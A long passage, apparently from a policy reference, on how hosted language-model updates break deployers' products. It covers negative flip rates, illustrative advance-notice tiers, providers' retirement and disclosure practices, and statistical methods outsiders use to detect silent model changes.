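| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 365 | 12.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 | 9.2% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 274 | 9.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 234 | 7.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 | 7.2% |

Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor, but on 7% of the questions it was wrong where its predecessor had been right. This rate depends heavily on the task. On a test of school mathematics, Qwen3 missed only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly.

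Some of these flips happen by chance. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that if two models guess at random on questions with two options, a quarter of the questions will look like negative flips. To correct for this, they estimate the share of questions that the old model got right by guessing, multiply it by the new model's error rate, and subtract the result from the flip rate. Applied to the Qwen3 figure, with ten options per question, the correction removes about 3.7 points and leaves a rate of about 8.5%.

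To account for chance, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version every question ten times. On 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3 was reliably better than Qwen2.5 on 306 and reliably worse on 254, with an average gain of 2.8 points. The typical change among these questions was equivalent to nine in ten answers going from wrong to right, or the reverse. One check, which shuffled the version labels, could not rule out chance as an explanation for the number of losses, but it did rule out chance for a similar update to Llama.

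Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen3 got worse at law, while both improved in the other three subjects tested. A law firm that chose Qwen3 for its higher average would have got a worse model for its purposes.

Cacioli also found that asking each question only once often misidentifies flips. For the Llama update, a quarter of the questions that appeared to change on a single try had not reliably changed, and single tries missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. A provider could therefore report a roughly accurate total while giving deployers a poor list of what had broken.

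It is unclear how well these numbers carry over to frontier models. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models before and after further training and found low to moderate losses in most cases, with larger models generally losing less. But they object to averaging, because forgetting one fact does not "average out" when the model recalls another. Recalling another fact would not help a deployer whose product depended on the forgotten one.

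### Making updates break less

Providers can't avoid flips just by keeping their changes small. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in language models after even the slightest changes to training. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) found them within a single training run. When the researchers rechecked problems a model had mastered, it was making some mistakes again in 269 of 1,275 checks.

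Training can reduce the problem. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on for the new model. They trained it to imitate the new model on tokens it predicted correctly and the old model on tokens it got wrong. This cut negative flips by up to 40%, for instance in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. The method requires access to the weights, so only the provider could use it on a hosted model. Merging the weights of two models is simpler, but Harmon and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably prevent losses.

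Another option is to keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. In the best of three cases, accuracy rose by 1.8 points compared with using only the new model. In the other two it stayed the same or fell slightly, because the old model also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. No single warning sign worked for every task and update, and most of those tested depend on internal data that providers don't expose through an API.

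A tier based on flips would give providers a reason to invest in methods that reduce flips, since an update that broke less could be released with less notice.

### Uses the provider cannot see

A provider's own tests will never include every deployer's work, so deployers could supply their own. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that a company keep a frozen set of cases, drawn from its core workflows and past failures, and rerun it whenever the provider or model version changes. The tests would check for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive information, but not for harmless changes in wording. Deployers could give copies of their tests to the provider to run before each update.

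Using deployers' own tests to decide whether a change is major has several problems. A hospital's most useful test cases may contain patient records that it can't share, and small deployers may never write any tests. If a provider holds thousands of test sets, some will fail after almost every update, so it can't let one failure put the change in a high tier for everybody. It could instead give early notice only to the deployers whose tests failed. That would be more precise than a single tier, but it would leave out deployers that supplied no tests, and they may need the warning most.

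### Small changes that add up

Suppose a provider must give notice when an update breaks more than 2% of items. It could make ten updates that each break 1% without giving notice. If they all break different items and repair none, the final version fails on 10% of the items that the deployer saw the original version get right. If the provider had to compare every update with a fixed baseline instead of the previous version, it would have to give notice at the third update.

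Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a suitable measure, which adds up the sizes of the differences between two versions' scores on several broad capabilities. If two successive updates each lower one score by two points and leave the others unchanged, the total difference from the baseline is four points. They prefer this to looking only at the largest single difference, which can hide many smaller ones.

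Changes in opposite directions cancel out, however. A model that gains two points and then loses them is back at the baseline, even though deployers have had to cope with two changes. The provider would also have to compare each update with the previous version. Even then, the score can stay the same while many individual answers change. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability scores for deciding whether a model is legally new, partly because comparisons of individual answers depend so much on the choice of questions. That dependence is useful for warning deployers, because the questions can come from the deployer's own field.

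Baselines also go out of date. After a year of progress, every new version will differ so much from the original that every update will look major. Someone has to reset the baseline, and a provider free to choose the date could do it just before a big change. Resetting it whenever deployers receive a full notice would prevent that, although a deployer that joined later will have tested a version other than the baseline.

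Even a fixed baseline won't help much if the provider tests each change separately. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026 reached different groups of users on different schedules, and Anthropic reports that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The provider therefore has to compare the whole service, as deployers receive it, with the baseline.

### Improvements that break products

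*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether answers from three dated versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 met a range of requirements. After updates, performance stayed stable or improved in most cases but got worse in 22.9% of them. Between the May and August versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

Large losses were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt didn't state as for those it did. A newer model may follow written instructions better but lose behaviors that the deployer liked and never thought to ask for. Writing every requirement into the prompt has a drawback, because models in the same study met each requirement less reliably as the list grew.

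A prompt that works well with one version of a model may also work less well with another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) replaced older models with newer ones in systems that judge search results, leaving the prompts unchanged. A rubric-based prompt led to many more regressions than the other prompt tested, and major overhauls of a model caused the most problems. After a successful upgrade, going back to the old version could break more than the upgrade had. A provider may therefore also need to give notice when it withdraws an update that deployers have adapted to.

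The obvious remedy is to count every substantial change, including one that raises the average. Echterhoff and colleagues would also count cases where the model replaces one wrong answer with another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. The drawback is that the biggest improvements would wait longest. Providers could reduce this problem by offering the new version under its own name immediately and delaying only the switch of the alias.

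### Tests that providers can prepare for

When a test determines a company's obligations, the company has a reason to optimise for that test, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A provider could train a model until it showed no flips on a known set of tests, even though its behaviour had changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use questions that are not public. They expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

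Rotating the test questions conflicts with the fixed baseline, since a score on this year's questions can't be compared with a score on last year's. The tester can solve this by running the old version on the new questions, but only if the provider has kept that version available. The questions are also hard to keep private, because anyone who tests a hosted model has to send them to the provider's servers.

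A provider could also manipulate the negative flip rate by adding easy questions to the test. In the worked example, adding 15,000 questions that both versions answer correctly would lower the rate from 5% to 2%, even though the update still breaks the same 500 answers. This could also happen by accident. Cacioli had to set aside 52% of the questions for Llama and 67% for Qwen because both versions always got them right or always got them wrong, so those questions couldn't show a change. Adding easy questions would leave negative flip impact at 62.5%, but adding questions too hard for either version would lower it. Somebody other than the provider should probably choose the questions.

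### An illustrative set of tiers

The four tiers below are original to this reference, and their numbers are only examples. The kind of change sets the lowest tier the provider can use. Test results can raise the tier but never lower it, much as good results alone don't move a drug change to a lighter track. The provider compares the new version with the previous one and with the last version it announced under Tier 3 or 4. Urgent safety fixes would need separate rules.

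| Tier | Changes that belong in it | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | Work on servers or speed that leaves weights and settings alone, if answers vary no more than between two runs of the old version | The public, in a dated log, within five days after the change |
| 2. Notice | A new system prompt, safety classifier, routing rule, retrieval system, tool, default computing budget or numerical precision, and any kind of change not listed elsewhere | Deployers, seven days before |
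| 3. Early notice | New weights under an existing name; or any change that makes 3% of all items newly wrong, or 10% in a subject with at least 200 items, or that moves refusals or correct formatting by five points in either direction | Deployers, 30 days before, with access to both versions in the meantime |
| 4. Review | A new dangerous capability, or a weaker safeguard against large-scale harm | Deployers, as in Tier 3; a regulator also receives a new risk assessment and can object within the 30 days |

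New weights start in Tier 3 because all five updates that Sheng and Lu tested on MMLU-Pro would have passed the 3% threshold anyway. A new snapshot with its own name would not need early notice, since it doesn't affect deployers who don't choose it.

Four real changes and one invented one would fall into these tiers as follows.

| Change | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI makes GPT-5.2 about 40% faster, February 2026 | 1 | The weights stayed the same; this assumes that tests showed only ordinary variation |
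| Anthropic lowers the default effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | 2 | It changed the default computing budget, and tests showed only slightly worse results |
| Anthropic tells Claude to write less, April 2026 | 2 at launch, 3 on later evidence | It changed the system prompt; a broader test then showed a 3% drop |
| OpenAI releases the flattering version of GPT-4o, April 2025 | 3 | It had new weights, so the favourable test results would not have lowered the tier |
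| A provider adds a tool that lets a model break into well-defended networks for the first time (invented) | 4 | It creates a new dangerous capability |

The instruction to write less is harder to classify. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, at least 3% of the items must have gone from right to wrong, which is enough for Tier 3. But Anthropic found the drop only after release, so at launch it would have put the change in Tier 2 in good faith. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add a gradual rollout and a "soak" period, in which engineers watch a change before extending it, for any change that might make the model less capable. With those checks, the company might have found the drop early enough to choose the right tier.

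The tiers would also considerably slow some providers. Under Tier 3, DeepSeek would have had to announce both of its September 2025 updates to deepseek-chat in August, or release the new versions under their own names and leave the alias unchanged.

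## What deployers are told today and what advance notice would add

Providers usually e-mail deployers weeks or months before they withdraw a model. They are much less consistent about warning deployers before they change the behavior of a model that stays available. The tiers above would require that warning.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to measure what companies disclose after a model's release. It covers nine providers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which are services such as Amazon Bedrock and Together AI that offer models from several developers.

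One rater answered 29 questions about each provider and four about each host, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then audited the evidence behind the scores but did not rescore the companies, so it is unclear how often a second rater would have disagreed. The average provider got 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37, and Meta scored lowest, with 8, though Meta restricted access to its API for part of the study, which made some answers hard to check.

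| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Lists the snapshot that each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags changes that matter for safety | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes its changelog in a form that software can read | 2 of 9 |

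Abraham and Bucknall say in their text that four providers record changes in behaviour, but the code beside it gives three. On either count, most providers record launches and prices more reliably than changes to models that deployers already use. The Scorecard also covers whether providers notify developers of changes, but the paper gives no total for that question.

Other researchers have long asked for better records. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave developers credit for guaranteeing that a fixed version number always meant the same model, and for describing each change in terms a technical reader could follow. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. New questions and newly added companies may explain some of the drop.

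### Notice of retirement

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants such as those tuned for chat or coding. Preview models may get only two weeks. OpenAI can also shorten these periods if safety or legal compliance requires it. On 11 June 2026, it announced that it would shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot on 11 December, six months later.

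Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for some retirements it announced in 2025, but in 2026 it gave 60 to 62 days every time it set a date. It also lists the earliest date each current model could be retired, generally a year after release. It e-mails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, and tells those who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves.

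The cloud company DigitalOcean, which hosts openly available models such as Llama, first e-mails customers 14 days before it retires a model. That is very short notice, but anyone can download Llama's weights, so a deployer could move to another host or run the model itself, which it can't do with Claude or GPT.

Google has no comparable fixed period in its release notes. It recently gave 29 days' notice for one well-established model and 14 for a newer one.

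| Company | Usual or minimum notice | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised variants; as little as two weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | They fail |
| Google, developer API | Varies; 14 and 29 days in recent cases | They fail or go to a newer model |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | They fail |

A model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere withdrew one of its Command R models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it until August 2026. A deployer can sometimes gain months by changing hosts, but a deployer that reads only the developer's page may plan for the wrong date.

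Retirement notices tend to give deployers a date and a recommended replacement, but deployers usually have to find out for themselves how the replacement behaves. Sometimes no suitable replacement is available yet. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a company with live products asked which model to move to, because the newer ones were all still previews.

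### When a retired name keeps working

If a provider switches a model off, the deployer's software gets an error and somebody notices. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a shutdown as the model being "completely turned off". But Google has sometimes redirected requests for a retired model to a newer one, so the retirement amounts to an update.

On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was now sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. It had released gemini-3.7-flash eight weeks earlier. Neither of the replaced models was a preview or had a "latest" alias as its name, so a deployer could reasonably have thought it had chosen a fixed version. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning of either switch, though the company may have e-mailed customers. Even a name with a date in it may not refer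 to a fixed version. In May 2025, Google pointed gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a version it released that same day.

Google gave more warning in later cases, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts the company's announcements. On 2 November it announced that requests for gemini-2.5-pro would go to gemini-3.8-flash from 1 December, and listed the changes that could break customers' software. Six weeks before that announcement, it had told customers that the 2.5 models were not deprecated. On 1 December it gave two weeks' notice that gemini-4-carbon would replace gemini-4-argon, which was released in October. It warned that the new model might think for longer on hard tasks, which could make answers slower and more expensive.

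Rerouting probably helps a deployer that missed the e-mail, since its product keeps running, though it may run badly. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* explains that the model ignores "temperature", a setting that controls how much answers vary. A deployer that had set a low temperature on gemini-2.5-pro to get consistent answers would lose that control without seeing an error.

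Under the illustrative tiers, rerouting would count as new weights under an existing name and require 30 days' notice with access to both versions. Google gave 29 days' notice for gemini-2.5-pro and fewer than 15 for gemini-4-argon.

### What a useful notice contains

A deployer has to decide whether a change affects it, what to retest, and what to do if the tests fail. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* describes a hypothetical public agency that tests a model on Friday, repeats the test on Monday, and gets different answers. The agency can't tell whether the model changed or its own test was unreliable. It needs a record of versions, a measure of how they differ, and advice on moving between them.

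Abraham and Bucknall cite a 2024 study of updates in which Eyuboglu and colleagues used the term "model changelists". A changelist for a language model would need to include more than the new version's name. The invented notice below uses the figures from the earlier worked example, in which an update raised accuracy but broke 5% of answers.

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected identifiers | The alias example-chat moves from snapshot A to snapshot B; requests that name snapshot A do not change |
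| Date | Announced 1 March; the alias moves on 31 March |
| Tier | 3, because snapshot B has new weights |
| Reason | Further training to improve coding |
| Measured differences | On 10,000 items, accuracy rises from 90% to 92%; 7% of items become right and 5% become wrong |
| Known regressions | In medical coding, 15% of items become wrong |
| Test access | Snapshot B is available under its own name from 1 March |
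| Overlap | Snapshot A stays available until 29 June, 90 days after the switch |

A list of model identifiers can confuse people. In *Impact of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite GA on existing Gemini 2.5 Flash*, a developer who had received an e-mail about one Gemini model asked whether it affected two products built on another. A provider can avoid this by using its usage records to tell customers which of their projects have recently called the affected model. OpenAI and Anthropic already use such records to decide who gets an e-mail about a model's retirement.

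Known regressions are the hardest part of a notice to get right, because a provider that tests less will find fewer to report. The notice should therefore list the tests the provider ran. If OpenAI had reported "no known regressions" for the flattering version of GPT-4o, deployers would have needed to know that the company had not tested for flattery.

Software companies often use *semantic versioning*, in which the first part of a version number goes up when a change will break existing uses. The same signal would be convenient for models, but providers often can't tell whether an update will break a particular product. An update that ruined a medical coding tool could be minor to a games company. Both companies would learn more from the update's tier and measured differences than from a version number.

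When Google replaced a ready-made agent called Antigravity in September 2026, its notice made such information easy to use. Customers who ran the agent on Google's servers and read only its final text needed to change one name. For those who ran its tools on their own computers, Google listed the old and new commands side by side. The notice came 18 days before the old agent shut down, but customers could see at once how much work they had to do.

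### How much warning is enough

Judging by the VentureBeat survey, 14 days would be too short for most model swaps, and 30 days too short for more than a third. Many updates need less work than a swap, but moving from gemini-2.5-pro to gemini-3.8-flash is effectively a swap.

Long notice periods work badly for aliases, though, because many deployers use an alias to get the newest model. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July 2026, 3.7 on 13 August and 3.8 on 2 September. With 30 days' notice given on 13 August, an alias would have moved to 3.7 on 12 September, ten days after 3.8 came out.

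Keeping the old version available after the switch is a better way to give deployers time. In the invented notice, a deployer that finds a problem in the first week can pin snapshot A and has nearly four months to adapt. The alias still moves after 30 days for everybody else. This overlap should be long enough for most companies, though a medical device maker that needs a regulator's permission may need more time.

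Seven days' notice of a Tier 2 change, such as a new safety classifier, gives a deployer time to rerun its existing tests but not to rebuild much. Where possible, the provider should also offer a setting that temporarily restores the old behaviour, though it can reasonably refuse to do this for a safeguard.

### Pinning instead of notice

A simpler rule would require providers to offer fixed snapshots of their models and keep each one available for a year or more. Deployers could then switch to a newer version when they were ready, and nobody would have to argue about tiers. Anthropic already comes close to this. For a company that calls the model directly and writes its own instructions, staying on a fixed snapshot probably prevents more trouble than any notice would.

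Pinning doesn't help deployers whose provider has no documented snapshots to pin, and four of the nine providers in the Scorecard had none. Other parts of the service can still change, so a pinned snapshot "narrows the window but does not close it", as tianpan.co's *Your Model Update Is a Breaking Change* (2026) puts it. The pinned model itself may also need an urgent fix.

When the overlap ends, the deployer has to deal with all the changes at once, and some products may never work as well on the replacement. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer complained about losing the only model that could reliably do one of their app's tasks, and claimed that Gemini 3 Flash invented answers 90% of the time on that task. This is one person's account, but more warning would not have solved the problem it describes.

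Old versions also take up computing capacity. Anthropic gives this as its reason for retiring models, and in September 2026 Google limited its 2.5 models to existing users partly to keep enough capacity. The longer the required overlap, the more versions a provider has to run at once for a shrinking number of customers.

### Contracts instead of a general duty

A deployer with enough bargaining power can negotiate the notice it needs. A hospital might ask for 90 days' notice and a veto, while a games company might prefer a lower price. A contract can reflect these differences better than a general rule, and the parties can agree to one without waiting for legislation.

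Providers already offer some customers better terms than others. OpenAI invites developers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity. Google appears to keep models available longer on Google Cloud, its platform for businesses, than on its developer API. Google Cloud lists the retirement date for Gemini 4 Argon as 13 October 2027 "or later", exactly a year after the model's release, while the developer API will have offered it for nine weeks.

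A start-up or a small clinic usually has to accept the provider's standard terms. Companies further down the chain are in a weaker position, because they may have no contract with the provider and depend on an intermediary to pass warnings on. The automation company Make passed on one such warning in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, which told its customers which automated workflows would fail and what to replace. A legal duty could require providers' direct customers to forward notices. It could also set minimum terms and let larger companies negotiate for more.

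### Deployers' own tests

Deployers need their own tests whatever the law requires. Only they know what their product must do, and their tests can catch accidental changes that the provider doesn't know about. One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Zeno* (2023), a paper on a tool for testing models, described a team that relied on Google's speech-to-text service. After an update, the service stopped transcribing filler words such as "um", which the team's product needed, so the team moved to Amazon's service.

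Without notice, a deployer can test an update only after its customers have started using it. The deployer also needs many test cases to detect a modest decline. Suppose an update breaks 5% of a deployer's cases and fixes 2%, a net loss of three percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that loss at the usual 5% significance level, the deployer would need about 600 cases, far more than many small companies have.

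The practitioners in *Zeno* also ran their tests inconsistently and with different tools, so they often lost the record of how earlier versions had performed. Providers may discontinue their own testing tools. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its platform for such tests on 30 November, and recommended another tool, Promptfoo.

Self-testing doesn't protect companies that have nobody to write the tests, or customers who use the product between an update and the next test run. Advance notice reduces the work of testing, because a deployer can concentrate it in the weeks when the model is about to change. If the notice lists medical coding as a weak point, a hospital also knows to add test cases for it.

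### What notice would cost providers

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed thresholds because these would raise compliance costs, bring more audits and reduce flexibility. The two don't estimate the costs, but a rough calculation suggests that running the tests would be a small part of them. At $20 per million tokens of output, the standard price Releasebot reports for Gemini 4 Carbon, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens from each of two versions would cost about $400. Answers ten times as long would cost about $4,000, and the provider would pay less than its public price.

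Writing good tests, marking the answers, investigating failures and keeping old versions running would all cost much more. Delay is another drawback, though a provider need not hold back new snapshots. Smaller providers would find this harder, so a law could exempt those below a revenue threshold, as California does for some of its duties. Customers of exempt providers would then have to rely on contracts and their own tests.

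Trade secrets are a weaker objection. The invented notice reveals nothing about training data or methods, and competitors could test snapshot B themselves once it was available. Providers may worry more about publishing a list of things their new model does worse. If only one company did this, its rivals could use the list in their advertising, which is a reason to apply the duty to all large providers at once.

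### Too many notices

Deployers will stop reading notices if most of them don't matter. *Update Opacity* argues that disclosing every change would overload users and disrupt their work. It proposes setting thresholds for disclosure and adapting the information to each audience. A clinician treating an emergency, for example, can't stop to read technical documentation. For a hosted model, the provider would send the full notice to the hospital's technical staff, who would tell clinicians only about changes that affected their work.

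Important changes are easy to miss in Google's release notes. In Releasebot's copy, Google made announcements on ten days in November 2026. On three of those days, it announced that requests for an existing model would go to another one. On a fourth, it mentioned within its announcement of the new Gemini 4 Hydrogen that Hydrogen had become the default model for the Antigravity agent. A deployer using that agent would have had to read the launch announcement closely to learn that the agent's model had changed.

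Providers should send change notices separately from product news, and only to customers who use the affected service. They should also publish the notices in a machine-readable format so that deployers can start tests automatically when one arrives.

Even a short, well-targeted notice won't help deployers that have nobody to act on it. A provider could offer them a second alias that moves to each new version only near the end of the overlap, after larger deployers have had months to find and report the worst problems.

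## Checking that a change was declared and put in the right tier

A deployer that receives no notice can't tell whether the model is unchanged or the provider changed it without saying so. When a notice does arrive, the provider has written it, chosen the tier and probably run the tests behind it. A regulator, an auditor or a suspicious deployer might therefore want to check whether the served model changed, whether the change was as large as the provider declared, and whether the served model is the one the provider evaluated for safety.

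Outsiders can now detect many changes to a model for a few dollars a year. Measuring the size of a change takes much more data. Outsiders also can't reliably match a model to its evaluation without the provider's help.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model usually words its answers differently each time, so a different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. Answers can still differ when the deliberate randomness is turned off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues turned it off and sent 100 queries to two open models, using both commercial APIs and their own copies of the models. The API answers never exactly matched those from their own copies, which they attributed to differences in hardware and software.

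A tester therefore needs many answers from each version and a *two-sample test*, which estimates whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed one for hosted models. It works as follows:

1. The tester picks some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue.
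2. The tester collects about ten answers to each prompt from the API and ten from a reference. For an open model, the reference can be the developer's published weights. For a closed model, it has to be the same API at an earlier date, so the tester must have started collecting before the change.
3. The tester measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets.
4. To allow for chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and repeats the measurement. If the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the model has probably changed.

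The measure of difference is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity of two old answers) + (average similarity of two new answers) − 2 × (average similarity of an old answer and a new one)

Similarity here means the number of places where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long. Two old answers match in 20 places on average, two new ones in 22, and an old and a new one in 15. The MMD is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15) = 12. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the MMD would be close to zero.

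A test's *power* is its chance of catching a real change. In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or altered to leave a hidden watermark in their text. Its power was much lower when they only halved the numerical precision from 32 to 16 bits. The test caught further training more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester doesn't have to guess which subject the provider used for training.

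In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to Meta's Llama models on 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model on one company's API). Eleven endpoints, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter answers.

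### Cheaper ways to watch for changes

A single audit is cheap, but a silent update can happen on any day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate that collecting samples for this test every hour would cost about $146 a year for one endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for the method they developed.

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. These numbers contain far more information than the chosen token. To check whether a model has changed, a tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the log probabilities. They fluctuate a little from one request to the next, so the tester compares their averages over two periods, then shuffles the measurements between periods to see whether chance could explain the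 difference. In experiments on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to openly available models. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, so it is unclear what most of these changes were. In at least one case, the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text of the tokens had changed, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

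The main drawback is that only 23% of the endpoints accessible through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025. Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold them, since researchers have used this kind of output to work out parts of a closed model's internal design.

A second method, B3IT, needs only the model's visible text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these "border inputs" sometimes produce one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

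To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples each kept prompt 50 times to establish a baseline. Later checks use five prompts with three samples each. One prompt would not be enough. If its two possible tokens are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½) even when nothing has changed.

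Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found shifts lasting at least four days on eight of them. One of these shifts matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

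| Method | What the tester needs | Yearly cost per endpoint, sampling hourly | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text and a reference set of answers | $146 | Small changes in precision; changes that affect few requests |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 | Most endpoints don't return them; small add-ons to a model are hard to detect |
| B3IT | The first token of the output and control over randomness | $2.20 | Hidden reasoning; about a quarter of endpoints have no suitable prompts |
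| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | Compressed models often score about the same as the originals |

(B3IT's cost covers a complete check every hour. The others cover one round of samples an hour, which the tester pools over a longer period.)

B3IT would probably work less well on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ignores the setting that controls randomness. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that the tester may also have to find new border inputs after each change, and proposes using a fixed set of prompts for every endpoint instead.

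### Changes that these methods miss

A change that reaches only some requests is much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test did no better than chance when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model and the rest from the original. Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected a smaller share of requests than that even in its worst hour, so a test of this kind could easily have missed it. A provider determined to cheat could also treat suspected test requests differently from ordinary ones, and an outside tester can never fully rule this out.

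Researchers have mostly tested these methods on changes to the model itself. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that little research has examined whether outsiders can reliably detect a new system prompt or safety classifier. A monitor that sent only the letter "x" would miss a switch to a stricter classifier, since both the old and new versions would presumably let the letter through. It would also miss a new search index or a revised tool. Cheap monitoring would therefore help most with detecting undeclared new weights and much less with detecting changes to other parts of a service.

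Even when a tester finds a change, it may be hard to say who made it, because many deployers reach models through intermediaries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) is about testing whether an intermediary serves the model it advertises. A regulator that saw a change through an intermediary would have to repeat the test on the provider's own API before accusing the provider.

### Measuring how large a change was

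Log-probability tracking can detect a single training step that no deployer would notice, so an alarm is little help in choosing the right tier. MMD measures how far a model's outputs have shifted, but not how harmful the shift is. Gao and colleagues found that it explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. To show that a provider chose too low a tier, a tester has to measure the behaviour that the tier depends on.

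Refusals are a good example. Suppose a model refuses 2% of ordinary requests and a deployer suspects that an update has raised this to 4%. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per version.

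The 1,140 prompts must be independent. Asking 114 questions ten times each would not be enough, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Giving both versions the same prompts usually produces a more precise result than using separate sets, but the old version must still be running or the tester must have a complete set of its earlier answers.

Detecting smaller changes in rarer behaviours takes far more data. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 prompts per version, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. A dangerous behaviour could therefore double in frequency with no realistic chance that a small company would notice.

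Proving that a change crossed a threshold is even harder. In the illustrative tiers, a five-point move in refusals puts a change in Tier 3. Suppose refusals rise from 2% to 8%, and the provider has declared the change as Tier 2. With 1,140 prompts per version, the tester would almost certainly detect the rise, but the margin of error would be about 1.8 points either way. If the tester estimated a six-point rise, the true rise could be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.8 points, and the provider could argue that it stayed under five. The tester would need about 7,300 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of less than five points.

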